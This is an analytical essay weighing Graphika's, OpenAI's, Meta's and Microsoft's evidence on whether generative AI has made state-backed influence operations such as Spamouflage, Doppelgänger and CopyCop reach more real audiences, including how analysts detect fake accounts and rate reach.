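# Graphika's evidence in debates over the real impact of AI-enabled disinformation

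## What Graphika found in Spamouflage and other operations

Graphika is a US company that maps online communities and investigates the people who try to manipulate them. Much of its public work concerns influence operations, which are coordinated attempts to sway a public while hiding who is behind them. Long before generative AI, governments ran these operations with paid writers, stolen photographs and imitation news sites. Around 2022 the work became much cheaper. Software could write a script or create an artificial newsreader in minutes, and many researchers expected the results to be more convincing and harder to catch. Graphika has documented states' use of these tools since early 2023. It keeps finding roughly the same thing, that the operations produce a great deal of new content but few real people respond to it. Both sides of the argument over AI and disinformation now cite its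 work.

Graphika sells threat monitoring. It advertises that it has briefed more than 60 government agencies and that NATO and the European Parliament use its services. Its other customers include banks, technology firms and media companies. The company has little to gain from reporting that threats fail, which makes the low numbers below somewhat more credible. It also has a commercial reason to keep describing the operations as worth watching.

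### How Graphika judges reach

Most of Graphika's claims about impact rest on authentic engagement, meaning views, likes, comments and shares from real users outside the operation. To measure it, analysts must first identify the accounts the operators control. They look for stock photographs in profiles, inconsistent biographies, accounts that reshare one another's posts, and material that other research teams have independently traced to the same operation. Operators' slips also help analysts identify accounts. Graphika's *The #Americans* (2024), a study of fake American voters on X, describes a supposed journalism student with "no home in America" who posted a line of Chinese about a utility bill. It also describes a supposed anti-war activist who promoted a discussion group called "NO WAR". Eleven of the group's 25 members were among the 15 fake X accounts the analysts had already identified.

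Once analysts know which accounts belong to a network, they can see who replies to its posts or shares them, because each reply or share comes with an account name they can check. A public view counter doesn't show who viewed a post, so nobody looking at it can tell whether a view came from a voter in Ohio, a bot, or one of the operator's colleagues.

Graphika uses "likely" to mean a probability of 55 to 80%, "very likely" to mean 80 to 95%, and "almost certainly" to mean 95 to 99%. Its separate confidence levels describe how good the sourcing is.

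Another weakness of counting engagement is that the totals don't show where the content went. In FutureLearn's *Measuring Impact of Disinformation Campaigns*, Ben Nimmo, a former director of investigations at Graphika, discusses the problems with engagement statistics and asks where a story is spreading and who is picking it up. Much the same questions underlie *The Breakout Scale*, which he published with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in 2020. The scale sorts operations into six categories, using only evidence that outsiders can observe and check as soon as the posts appear.

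| Category | How far the operation gets |
|---|---|
| One | It spreads within one community on one platform |
| Two | It spreads within one community on several platforms, or through several communities on one platform |
| Three | It spreads through several communities on several platforms |
| Four | It leaves social media, and mainstream media amplify it |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other high-profile people amplify it |
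| Six | It sets off a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

A high rating shows that content spread, but not whether it persuaded anyone. Brookings presented this as the scale's advantage, because analysts can use it without measuring changes in the behaviour of the people targeted. The categories also depend on whether a kind of breakout happened at all, not how often, so one post that happens to get picked up can raise the rating of an operation whose other posts nobody read.

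### Spamouflage before generative AI

Graphika's longest record is of Spamouflage, a large pro-China influence operation it has tracked since 2019. Other researchers call it Dragonbridge or Storm-1376. Its operators use fake and hijacked accounts on more than 40 platforms to push videos and cartoons that praise China and attack its critics. Graphika attributes the operation with high confidence to actors linked to the Chinese state. In 2023, Meta, the owner of Facebook, attributed it to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement.

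The early years are a useful baseline because the operators were already producing videos quickly and in large numbers but lacked an audience. In *Spamouflage Breakout*, Graphika's 2021 study of the network, Nimmo, Hubert and Cheng counted more than 1,400 unique videos between February 2020 and January 2021. The videos typically reacted to world events within 36 hours, and one on the storming of the US Capitol used footage that was 17 hours old. For 2019 and the first half of 2020, every comment, reply and share that the analysts identified came from inside the network.

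That changed in the second half of 2020, when the operators turned to an old technique. Alongside hundreds of crude fakes, they began running about a dozen Twitter accounts with some personality. The most successful, "He Jingrun", posed as a young woman, used a stolen profile picture, and mixed Spamouflage videos with retweets of Chinese diplomats. The diplomats retweeted the account in turn, as did Huawei Europe's verified account, which had more than five million followers. After China's ambassador to Panama quoted one of its posts, a video of a parade for Covid medics, a Panamanian news channel shared the same video with its 866,000 followers. Venezuela's foreign minister and the British politician George Galloway also amplified the network.

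By the table's definitions, a pickup by a news channel belongs in Category Four and one by a foreign minister arguably belongs in Category Five. Nimmo and colleagues cautioned that only a handful of the many thousands of assets had engaged real users. Still, Spamouflage first achieved measurable reach before its operators had any AI presenters, and it did so through other people's followers.

Russian material from the same period shows the risk of reading too much into any single result. In 2022 Graphika described political cartoons from a campaign it tied to people associated with past activity of Russia's Internet Research Agency, the "troll farm" of the 2016 US election. Earlier cartoons in the series had drawn significant authentic engagement. Those for the 2022 midterms drew almost none, despite a similar format and the same suspected authors.

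### AI presenters and fake Americans

In late 2022 Graphika's analysts found two Spamouflage videos of a new type on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Both carried the logo of "Wolf News", a likely fictitious media company, and featured a smartly presented news anchor. One accused the US government of "hypocritical repetition of empty rhetoric" on gun violence, and the other urged China and the United States to cooperate to help the world economy. The videos were otherwise typical of Spamouflage. They lasted between one and a half and three minutes and combined stock images and borrowed news footage with a robotic English voiceover.

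Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It*, published in February 2023, describes how analysts identified the anchors as avatars. The analysts first thought they were paid actors, since an unconnected operation in Pakistan had hired commercial script readers for fake news reports. Then they ran reverse image searches, which look for other copies of a picture online, and found the same two faces in marketing videos in English, Arabic, Romanian and Spanish that had nothing to do with China. In an advertisement for freight brokers, the male anchor introduces himself as Mr. Cruise and adds, "And I'm an avatar." The analysts traced both avatars to Synthesia, a British company whose software turns a typed script into a video of a synthetic presenter. Its website listed them under the names Anna and Jason.

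Synthesia's rules prohibited political content. Its subscriptions started at $30 a month, and a video took minutes to make. None of the Wolf News videos that Graphika identified got more than 300 views.

Graphika drew two conclusions from this, though people who cite the case tend to remember only one. The first was that AI was one tool among several, "not a magic cure-all". The scripts were full of grammatical errors, and the operators still relied on fake accounts to spread the videos. The second was a forecast that commercial AI products would let operators make increasingly high-quality deceptive content at greater scale and speed. Within weeks, the analysts had seen unidentified actors use the same tools for videos aimed at audiences in Burkina Faso. The two conclusions are compatible, since the first describes what had happened by early 2023 and the second what cheap production might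 lead to. But the evidence for the first is thin, because two videos from an operation that had long failed to find viewers are a weak basis for judging what more capable operators could do with a synthetic newsreader.

In *The #Americans*, published in September 2024, before the US presidential election, Graphika described 15 Spamouflage accounts on X and one on TikTok that posed as US citizens or as campaigners for peace and human rights, plus one persona that posed as a news outlet on several platforms. The accounts and the persona attacked Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and, less often, Donald Trump, and posted about homelessness, gun control and the war in Gaza. Some of the content was almost certainly AI-generated, but much of it was ordinary posts by real Americans that the accounts shared. An older pro-China persona that used to post in Korean had changed its name to "Common fireman" and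 put up a US flag.

Except for Harlan Report, the fake news outlet, the fakes failed to gain significant traction among real communities discussing the election. On X, its operators had presented "Harlan" first as a military veteran in New York, then as a 29-year-old Trump supporter, and finally as a 31-year-old Republican influencer in Florida. On TikTok, a July 2024 Harlan Report video mocking Biden reached 1.5 million views. Alabama Public Radio (2024) reported that the video was later removed.

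So Spamouflage does sometimes reach people, but it is harder to say what part AI played. Harlan had used a likely AI-generated face as a profile picture on X, and the same face had served as narrator in another Spamouflage video. But the Harlan Report videos typically consisted of real footage from US news broadcasts, cut to fit a phone screen, with a short caption in capitals across the top. Anyone with a free editing app could have made them. Graphika also did not break down who the 1.5 million viewers were. Fortune (2024) took the episode as a reminder that influence operations are "often a numbers game", in which more accounts and more posts raise the odds that one goes viral. If that's right, AI could matter a good deal by making posts easier to produce, even if the typical post reaches few people.

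### More output, little response

Graphika's *Falsos Amigos*, from August 2025, describes 11 web domains and 16 companion accounts on Facebook, Instagram, Mastodon, Threads and X. The sites presented themselves as independent news outlets but recycled English-language articles from CGTN, the international arm of Chinese state television. They almost certainly used AI tools to translate and summarise the articles, and published the results in English, French, Spanish and Vietnamese. The branding was also AI-generated. The source code of one site contained an image address with part of a prompt for DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, asking for a "vibrant and sleek logo design for a news website". The disguise was careless in other ways, with flowery summaries full of emojis and some thumbnails that still carried the CGTN logo.

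Graphika's *The "OrdinAIry People" Who Couldn't Steal Christmas* (2025) describes a network of more than 500 pro-Russian Telegram accounts that the company uncovered in late 2024. The operators likely used language models, the technology behind chatbots, to write comments from invented ordinary people. In December 2024, a channel about migration from Latin America shared a clip of a Peruvian policeman dressed as the Grinch raiding a drug den. Within minutes, the network posted 28 indignant replies about US policy and global priorities, some of which mentioned Ukraine. It also posted 45 comments about the Israel-Hamas war and US immigration under an advertisement for skincare products.

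Users complained about bots, and administrators deleted the posts or banned the accounts. These reactions are more informative than a low view count because they show that the audience saw the material and rejected it. Graphika concluded that generative AI changes the supply of plausible text but does not determine whether a community accepts it. But the posts failed because the prompts specified which topics to raise without accounting for context, which a more careful operator could fix.

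In November 2025, Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) compared nine operations that the company or others had exposed. It used the ABC method, which divides an operation into the actors who run it, their behaviour, and the content they publish. The report listed each operation under whichever of these three categories its use of AI best illustrated.

| Heading | Operation | Main use of AI | Reach, as Graphika describes it |
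|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Doppelgänger (Russia) | Articles for copies of real news sites | Little beyond existing pro-Kremlin communities |
| Actor | CopyCop (Russia) | Rewriting and translating news for invented outlets | Minimal engagement with its posts |
| Actor | Spamouflage (China) | Profile pictures, avatars, news anchors | No figure in this comparison |
| Behaviour | Falsos Amigos (very likely China) | Translation, summaries, logos | No figure in this comparison |
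| Behaviour | Shadow Play (pro-China) | Voiceovers and thumbnails for YouTube videos | Many views, little sign of real commenters |
| Behaviour | Sneer Review (likely China) | Short posts and the replies to them | No traction apart from artificial amplification |
| Content | Operation Overload (pro-Russia) | Voiceovers and altered videos of officials | Largely confined to its own echo chamber |
| Content | Operation Undercut (Russia-aligned) | Cartoons and altered videos | Confined to the network and its amplifiers |
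| Content | Celebrity impersonations (pro-India) | Imitated voices of famous people | Rising views without likes, comments or reposts |

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy compare these cases with a January 2023 forecast by researchers at Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory, who expected language models to bring more actors into influence operations and make campaigns larger, cheaper, more persuasive and harder to discover. The forecast was right about cost and scale. CopyCop alone set up more than 200 websites in 2025. The accounts behind Sneer Review argued both for and against China and promoted several other causes, which suggested to the analysts that a commercial contractor was using AI to serve many clients at once.

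The earlier expectations about quality did not come true. The operators put out AI slop, low-quality content mass-produced with generative AI, which was easy to spot by its broken grammar, stiff presenters, watermarked profile pictures, and articles with the prompt left in the text. The two analysts judged the earlier expectations "largely overstated" and found that the operations still had limited ability to reach organic audiences. Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describe a far more sophisticated kind of campaign, but the analysts had seen no compelling evidence of one in action.

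The finding on reach is less firm than the finding on production. It relies on publicly visible metrics, and Shadow Play is the only one of the nine for which *Cheap Tricks* gives a view count, a cumulative 120 million. For the rest, readers have to take phrases like "minimal engagement" on trust. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy call engagement with CopyCop's posts minimal, but in the same sentence they cite a finding by VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, that the operation achieved very high visibility. Both can be true if the stories spread in ways that the like counts on the original posts don't capture. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy also mention a proposal to add a D, for distribution, to the method. Distribution would cover the accounts, outlets, advertisements and influencers that carry content to an audience.

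### The 2026 midterms

On 30 October 2026, four days before the US midterm elections, Graphika published *The #Americans - Season 2*, its latest report on Spamouflage, which covers three sets of activity on X. As in 2024, accounts posed as Americans, took positions across the political spectrum and questioned whether US elections were honest. The operators again gave themselves away, this time by using full-width punctuation of the kind a Chinese-language keyboard produces.

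One set was a single account, SpeedySMM, which had 13,700 followers and succeeded an account that X had removed. In another, four accounts with Spamouflage histories boosted a conservative persona called Josiah Taylor, who had 14,700 followers. The remaining set centred on Coolture, a blog-style account about Philippine culture that had more than 200,000 followers. It posted nothing from 2022 to 2024, then returned with pro-China posts and divisive material about the United States. Graphika couldn't establish whether someone had hijacked the account or bought it.

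Most of the engagement came from small groups of accounts within each network, in what the analysts call closed amplification loops. The one exception they name is SpeedySMM, which isn't the largest account but regularly drew responses from real users as well as fake ones. Graphika points out that Coolture gave Spamouflage a built-in reach that most of its personas lack, but Coolture's followers are only a potential audience. People who followed it for posts about Philippine culture may have muted it years ago or may scroll past its posts about American politics.

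Graphika found little use of AI in these operations and mentions one AI-generated video, a critique of the democratic process. Operators may well have used language models to write posts without leaving traces, so the true share could be higher. But the methods the analysts could see were older. Operators took over established accounts, gave them new personalities, and had other accounts applaud them.

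Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University and has tracked Spamouflage, told the Associated Press that he saw "no chance" of it tipping any real political conversation (Tang, 2026, *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*). Linvill thought the network was much better at attacking and harassing members of the Chinese diaspora, which its accounts do very frequently as part of a wider effort by Beijing to silence views it dislikes. For that purpose, the accounts don't need to pass as Americans or win anyone over.

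## The view that generative AI has changed influence operations little

People who think the alarm over AI propaganda was overdone usually argue that generative AI has made content far easier to produce, but that getting anyone to look at it was always the harder job. In early 2020, before ChatGPT, Spamouflage already had plenty of videos and no real audience. A chatbot might have let it make ten times as many, but it wouldn't have given anyone a reason to watch them, and people have limited time to watch anything. Ben Nimmo, by then an investigator at OpenAI, made the same point in a May 2024 radio report carried by the station WFDD. He said the operations had new technology but still faced "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it". He also warned that operations which had failed for years could still find an audience.

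NBC News brought Graphika's evidence into this argument in November 2025, when it covered *Cheap Tricks*. The excerpts in Graphika's *Cheap Tricks Featured By NBC News* focus on the material's poor quality. Dina Sadek, who co-wrote the study, told NBC that the dangers were still real because one person "pressing buttons" could now produce all of it. Poor quality is a fairly weak basis for scepticism, since quality can improve with the next model, and the lack of an audience is a better one.

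Two years earlier, the academics Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had made the sceptical case about audiences in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), which disputed fears that AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and more personal. On quantity, they argued that people could already find far more misinformation than they consumed, and that a small minority who sought it out consumed most of it, so a larger supply would have little effect on everyone else. On quality, they pointed out that convincing fakes had been possible for years, but most producers of misinformation hadn't bothered to make them because a real photograph with a false caption was often enough. On personalisation, they argued that a message tailored to one voter still has to reach that voter, and may not be much more persuasive for being tailored.

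Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined AI incidents from the 2024 elections, collected by the magazine WIRED, in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). They found no intent to deceive in half of the incidents. They judged that someone could have made content similar to the deceptive half without AI at modest cost.

Neither argument depends on Graphika's work. Simon and his co-authors reasoned mainly from research on how people consume news, and Kapoor and Narayanan from WIRED's collection, so both conclusions would stand even if Graphika's engagement figures were wrong. The point about quality has aged the most, because AI video is now much better and cheaper than it was in 2023, while the point about demand has aged less because it doesn't depend on the fakes staying bad.

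### OpenAI's ratings

OpenAI has published the longest series of ratings that can be compared with Graphika's findings. It bans accounts that use ChatGPT for influence operations, looks for the resulting posts online, and often rates the operation on the Breakout Scale. These are its main ratings up to August 2026, and it issued more that October.

| Published | Operation | Category | What OpenAI found |
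|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five operations, including Spamouflage and Doppelgänger | None above Two | No meaningful gain in audience from its models |
| October 2024 | Networks that posted about elections | Two | Few or no likes, shares or comments on most posts |
| October 2024 | Stop News (Russia) | Three, later lowered to Two | Apparent partnerships with local organisations |
| February 2025 | Sponsored Discontent (China) | Four | Articles in Latin American media |
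| June 2025 | Sneer Review (China) | Low Three | Mixed engagement, some of it fake |
| October 2025 | Nine–emdash Line (China) | Two | Replies and reposts mostly from its own accounts |
| June 2026 | Data Center Bandwagon (China) | No separate rating | No meaningful breakout |
| June 2026 | Tech and Tariffs (China) | One | Little or no engagement, on one platform |
| August 2026 | International Burke Institute (Russia) | Low Three | Few views, but some sizeable Telegram channels |

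The first report, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), described operators who used the company's models to write comments and articles, invent biographies and debug code. The models helped them write more than they could have alone, with fewer language errors. Some also used the models to reply to their own posts, which makes an account look popular without adding readers. A few published the model's refusal messages by mistake.

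An operation can move up from a rating of One to Two by opening accounts on another site, so the difference between the two ratings is weak evidence of how many people it reached. OpenAI's case study *Operation "Spamouflage"* (2024) notes that the only visible views of some posts came from the company's own investigators, but Spamouflage still scored Two because it posted on many platforms.

OpenAI's October 2024 report, *Influence and cyber operations*, contains probably the best single case for the sceptics. An operation that OpenAI called A2Z, which mostly praised the government of Azerbaijan, used AI at nearly every stage, including to invent personas, analyse other people's posts and draft replies in about a dozen languages. OpenAI linked it to around 150 accounts on X and Facebook and judged that the same work would once have required a large team of trolls. But the most popular X account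 it found had 222 followers. Real people did sometimes reply, often to disagree. Relying on AI also made A2Z fragile. After OpenAI cut off its access in early June, the known accounts stopped posting and stayed inactive through the European, British and French elections.

The deception that spread furthest in that report hardly involved AI. In June 2024, an X account posted what looked like an error message from a Russian troll whose ChatGPT credits had run out. OpenAI found that the message couldn't have come from its models and had apparently been written by hand. Posts about it travelled at least a thousand times further than the original, and OpenAI put the hoax near the top of Category Three. People shared it because it was funny and fitted what they already believed about Russian trolls.

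OpenAI has also corrected its rating of Stop News, an operation that ran imitation news sites aimed at West Africa and Britain and looked like the work of a Russian marketing company. Its social media accounts had few followers, but a Welsh school, a Yorkshire church and a Californian business association appeared to have announced "information partnerships" with its sites. OpenAI took these as signs that real people were dealing with the operation, and rated it Three. VIGINUM, the French agency, and independent researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators seem to have exploited technical flaws in the organisations' websites to add the announcements without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI lowered the rating to Two in *Operation "Stop News"* (2025).

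That correction helps the sceptics, but the same update reports that by 2025 Stop News was also publishing videos with an AI newsreader, and that 50 of them on YouTube had drawn some 255,000 views. OpenAI saw no evidence that anyone had re-shared the videos or that news outlets had cited them, so the views didn't raise the score. The Breakout Scale can therefore give a video with thousands of views but no shares the same rating as a video with no views.

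The Category Four rating is the hardest to reconcile with the sceptical view. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) described a China-linked operation, Sponsored Discontent, whose social media posts did poorly but whose operators got long articles critical of the United States into Latin American media. OpenAI thought they may have paid for at least some of the placements, and couldn't establish how many people read the articles. A sceptic would answer that the newspapers supplied the audience, and that anyone can buy space for an article a human wrote. That is a fair answer, but it also implies that easily produced text becomes more useful once an operator has somewhere to publish it.

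By October 2025 the series was again reporting little engagement. The network described in OpenAI's *Operation "Nine–emdash Line"* (2025) mass-produced posts about the South China Sea and Hong Kong democracy activists, and its operators asked ChatGPT how to start a TikTok challenge. The advice doesn't seem to have helped, since most posts got minimal engagement or none. The accounts resembled those of Spamouflage, but OpenAI found no technical link.

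OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two campaigns by operators who probably worked in China. In one, they posed as ordinary Americans on X and blamed data centres for higher electricity bills, using comments, edited images and links to real news stories. In the other, they posted cartoons attacking US tariffs and technology policy, and were connected to accounts that falsely claimed hackers had compromised ChatGPT users' data. The report gives only one rating, Category One, under the tariff campaign. Because the campaigns attacked its own industry, OpenAI had a strong incentive to portray them as dangerous, so its finding that they achieved little is fairly credible. OpenAI argued that they still mattered because they showed which messages Chinese operators were testing.

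The most recent case in the table is a better test of what AI adds. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) concerns the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts with an Israeli address. Its website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and published a "sovereignty index" favorable to Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The institute presented an Australian food scientist as an authority on migration. One article on German politics referred to "the Svetofor coalition", apparently because a translation program had left the Russian word for "traffic light" untranslated.

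ChatGPT played a small part in the campaign. The operators used it mainly for posts promoting the site, and those posts got few views. Related Telegram channels generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each, and OpenAI placed the whole campaign at the lower end of Category Three. To look respectable, the operators relied mostly on plagiarism, which needs no AI. Their use of ChatGPT helped the investigators more than it helped them, because the investigators started with the AI-written posts and found the institute behind them. OpenAI was more cautious and thought the campaign mattered because of its infrastructure, which the operators could have expanded later.

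### Meta's changing assessment

Meta can see things that neither Graphika nor OpenAI can, including how operators connect to its services and what they pay for advertisements. For a while it was among the firmest sceptics. Euronews' *An EU Commission probe into Facebook and Instagram's handling* (2024) reported the main conclusion of Meta's August 2024 threat report, that AI had given operators "only incremental productivity and content-generation gains".

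After the US election, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, repeated that judgement in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (Clegg, 2024). He wrote that the feared wave of deepfakes and AI disinformation had not arrived in any significant way. Meta had removed around 20 new covert operations that year, and most of the networks it had disrupted had struggled to build real audiences. During the major elections, AI content on politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated.

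People often quote that last figure, but it is narrower than it sounds. It covers misinformation from anyone, so it doesn't measure covert operations. It also depends on what fact-checkers chose to examine and could recognise as AI. A chatbot's comment under a news story probably wouldn't be counted.

A year later, in its *Adversarial Threat Report* (December 2025), Meta said it had yet to see AI produce a "step change" in operators' ability to evade detection. Operators were getting more done with fewer people, but Meta hadn't seen this lead to greater success. It attributed this to still catching them early.

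Meta credits its own defences, whereas the academic sceptics think most people have little appetite for the material. If the academics are right, a platform could relax its moderation without much changing, but if Meta is right, the same content might do considerably better elsewhere. Clegg had already noted that several operations were moving to platforms with fewer safeguards. Meta usually blocks Doppelgänger's advertisements before anyone sees them, so we can't infer from their failure on Facebook how German or French readers would have reacted. The Telegram users who complained about bots in Graphika's *"OrdinAIry People"* study are better evidence for the academics' view.

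The networks described in Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in March, don't consistently support either explanation. An Iranian operation had 294 Instagram accounts, including one for an invented political scientist with AI-generated photographs, and gained negligible engagement from real communities. A Russian operation, which Meta tied to the news aggregator Ruposters, achieved significant organic reach with short videos, and Meta's account of it doesn't mention AI. The heaviest user of AI was a network that Meta attributed to the Pakistani military's public relations wing. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the network used AI to pick targets, write in several languages and generate lifelike video. About 64,000 accounts followed its Facebook pages, but it had also spent around $3,000 on advertising, so it is unclear how many of those followers it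 gained through AI.

Meta's tone changed in August 2026. The AI chapter of that month's *Adversarial Threat Report* (Meta, 2026) refers to the earlier reassurance, then states that "the underlying dynamics have shifted". Meta identified generative AI in every influence network it reported. According to the chapter, operators now use AI to build whole personas, with matching photographs, videos, biographies and even research articles, and have begun to automate the production and posting of content. It adds that operators working for states and for paying clients can make usable video in which a face stays consistent from one clip to the next.

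Meta has dropped its 2024 view that AI gives operators only incremental gains. It still says its defences work, because it continues to find networks through their behaviour and technical traces, which AI doesn't easily hide. But it now calls the defenders' advantage "likely not indefinite". It hasn't claimed that AI is bringing operators larger audiences.

Two of the August cases come close to raising that possibility. A commercial operation in Israel connected its fake accounts to an AI service that wrote relevant comments under its own posts to boost their organic reach. It was using AI for distribution, the part of an influence operation that sceptics say AI can't do. About 248,000 accounts followed the network on Instagram, though Meta doesn't say how many were real people. In the other case, 35 Iranian accounts posed as American students, activists and designers. Axios' *Meta disrupts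 Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reported that roughly 79,400 accounts followed the operation's Instagram meme pages and that a Meta spokesperson called the engagement "meaningful but limited". AI made some of the memes, but there is no public information on whether those did any better than the others.

### How independent the sources are

In May 2024 The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that OpenAI and Meta had reached similar conclusions about reach. Sceptics can also cite Graphika, but the three companies are more closely connected than they seem.

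Nimmo is the most obvious link between Graphika, Meta and OpenAI. He left Graphika in 2021 to work on influence operations at Facebook, now Meta, and moved in 2024 to OpenAI, where he co-wrote the October report that rated operations on his own scale. That report also arranges its cases by a version of the ABC method, which it credits to Graphika. Meta analyses operations with a "kill chain", a list of the steps an operator must complete, which Nimmo developed there with a colleague. Common methods make results easier to compare, but if they fail to detect some kind of influence, several teams are likely to miss it.

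The companies also pass cases to one another. OpenAI began investigating Stop News because of clues in a Meta report, and Microsoft's work led OpenAI to an Iranian operation. Meta later gave OpenAI its findings on a Russian network in Africa. *Cheap Tricks* draws on the same pool of cases. OpenAI discovered Sneer Review, and both Meta and OpenAI had written about Doppelgänger before Graphika included it. Anyone who counts the three companies' cases as separate confirmations will count Doppelgänger and Spamouflage three times each.

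Summaries of another team's case can also lose detail. *Cheap Tricks* says Sneer Review gained no traction beyond artificial amplification. OpenAI's earlier account was less clear-cut. It reported that two TikTok videos had collected 25,000 likes between them and that posts from the main X account typically got around 10,000 views. OpenAI also warned that the network had written many of the comments itself and that readers should treat all the figures with caution. That warning is a good reason to doubt the figures, but it doesn't show that no real people saw the content.

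Defenders of the three-witness argument can reply that each company sees different evidence, so an error in one kind of data may not appear in the others. OpenAI sees what operators ask for, including work they never publish, but says it doesn't always know how they distribute the results. Meta sees the accounts and the money on its own services. Graphika follows public posts across many sites and can read how communities respond. The companies also have different commercial interests. OpenAI and Meta both build AI models and would rather not find that such models are helping propagandists, while Graphika has the opposite incentive. Commercial bias therefore probably doesn't fully explain why all three agree that most of these operations reach few people.

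They share a blind spot, the operations that none of them detects. Meta noted in December 2025 that operators often spread their work over several companies' models, so each developer sees only harmless-looking pieces. OpenAI reported in 2026 that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises Chinese models that operators run on their own machines, where no American company can monitor the prompts. Evidence from outside this group is therefore especially valuable, and so far it is mixed. VIGINUM's research led OpenAI to lower its rating of Stop News, but VIGINUM judged CopyCop's reach to be greater than Graphika did.

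## The view that generative AI is transforming influence operations

People who think AI is transforming influence operations can accept nearly everything Graphika has reported about engagement, because they care more about how these operations will develop. In 2016 a government that wanted a thousand fake citizens who could hold a conversation had to hire people to play them, and today a handful of operators can run that many with software. Cheaper tools bring in more operators, and those who fail can try again a few months later with a better model. On this view, the low view counts mostly reflect operators' inexperience with the tools.

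Graphika's research supports part of this view. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found that operators now delegate core jobs such as writing and inventing personas to AI, which makes whole campaigns easier to outsource. That fits the forecast that Georgetown, Stanford and OpenAI researchers made in early 2023. In its summary of that work, OpenAI suggested that propagandists-for-hire who automated their writing might gain an advantage over competitors.

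The press used Graphika's work this way from the start. A February 2023 story by the news agency AFP about the Wolf News videos, carried by Hong Kong Free Press, opened with newsreaders who "appear stunningly real" and did not mention how few people had watched them. Jack Stubbs, Graphika's vice president of intelligence, told AFP that the company had not previously seen a state-aligned operation use AI-generated video of a fictitious person to deceive people about politics. He also said the videos were much like Spamouflage's older spam and showed the limits of deepfakes, but AFP put these remarks at the end. The Record's *Deepfake news anchors spread Chinese propaganda on social media* reported, well down the story, that each video had fewer than 300 views, then turned to concerns about greater scale and speed.

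That emphasis is defensible. The first use of a tool shows something new about what operators can do, whereas Spamouflage's lack of viewers was already well known. The faces were also good enough to fool Graphika's analysts at first, and software has since become much better at producing the scripts and voices that made the videos look poorly made. But operators don't always use the better software, and Graphika was still finding broken grammar and stiff presenters almost three years later.

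Alarmed coverage can also overstate its evidence. In *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, Drozdiak (2026) reported for Bloomberg that the three countries were using AI to "turbocharge" their efforts before the vote. Two sentences later, Drozdiak wrote that officials feared foreign operators could use AI to plan large campaigns against the midterms, but that it wasn't clear they were doing so.

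### Microsoft's reports on the same operators

Microsoft tracks state-backed hackers and propagandists, including Spamouflage. Its September 2023 report, *Sophistication, scope, and scale*, is the main source for the claim that AI had begun to win Chinese operators a real audience. The report says that some suspected Chinese accounts had been posting AI-generated images since about March. Real users reposted these more often than the awkward visuals of earlier campaigns, even when the images had obvious mistakes, such as a Statue of Liberty with too many fingers on the hand holding the torch.

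Microsoft gave no figures, so "higher levels of engagement" could mean thousands more reposts or an increase from two to ten. The claim also appears in a passage about a newer kind of account, run by real people who posed as American voters and replied to strangers' comments. Operators who put in that much effort would probably get more engagement with any picture, so AI may not be the cause. In a blog post announcing the report, Microsoft described the images as content that "could go viral", which was a prediction.

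The same report describes much less successful material. More than 1,800 accounts attacked Safeguard Defenders, a Spanish organisation that had exposed Chinese police stations abroad. They posted in many languages, even on Chess.com and Rotten Tomatoes, but real users rarely responded. The largest audience in the report belonged to more than 230 employees and affiliates of Chinese state media who appeared on camera as supposedly independent influencers and had at least 103 million followers combined.

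Seven months later, Microsoft's *Same targets, new playbooks* (2024) summed up its view of Chinese AI content in a heading, "AI surges (but fails to sway)". By then Spamouflage was using AI newsreaders more often, and Microsoft cited Graphika's Wolf News study for when the practice began. On the day of Taiwan's presidential election in January 2024, Spamouflage posted audio, probably synthetic, in which the businessman Terry Gou seemed to endorse a candidate. Gou had left the race and endorsed nobody. YouTube acted before many people heard the audio. Microsoft said it had not previously seen a state use AI content to try to influence a foreign election. It judged the effect on audiences low but added that the experiments "may prove effective down the line".

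| Content | Source | Finding on audience |
|---|---|---|
| Two Wolf News videos, early 2023 | Graphika | Fewer than 300 views each |
| AI images from suspected Chinese accounts, 2023 | Microsoft | More reposts than earlier images, no figures |
| Posts attacking Safeguard Defenders, 2022–23 | Microsoft | Rarely any meaningful engagement |
| Chinese AI content, mid-2023 to early 2024 | Microsoft | Uneven response, low effect on opinion |
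| Fake American voters, 2024 | Graphika | No significant traction except for Harlan Report |

The two companies mostly measured different things. Graphika assessed whether an operation had found an audience, while Microsoft's 2023 claim compared engagement with new and old images. If a typical image went from two reposts to ten, Microsoft could correctly report higher engagement even if Graphika was also right that hardly anyone had responded. They come closest to disagreeing about the fake American voters, and settling that would require Microsoft's numbers.

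Microsoft's later figures measure production. Microsoft (2025) gave state use of AI in influence operations its own section in the 2025 Digital Defense Report, its annual review of online threats. According to AP's *Microsoft*, the company found more than 200 cases in July 2025 in which hostile states had made fake content with AI, over ten times the 2023 figure. AP reported that this was more than double the July 2024 figure, while Zhou (2025), in *Microsoft*, reported that it was more than four times that figure.

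We can infer little about the total, even from the larger increase. Spamouflage alone made more than 1,400 videos in a year before it had any of these tools, so 200 instances can only be a sample of what states produced. The count could also have risen because Microsoft's analysts got better at recognising AI content.

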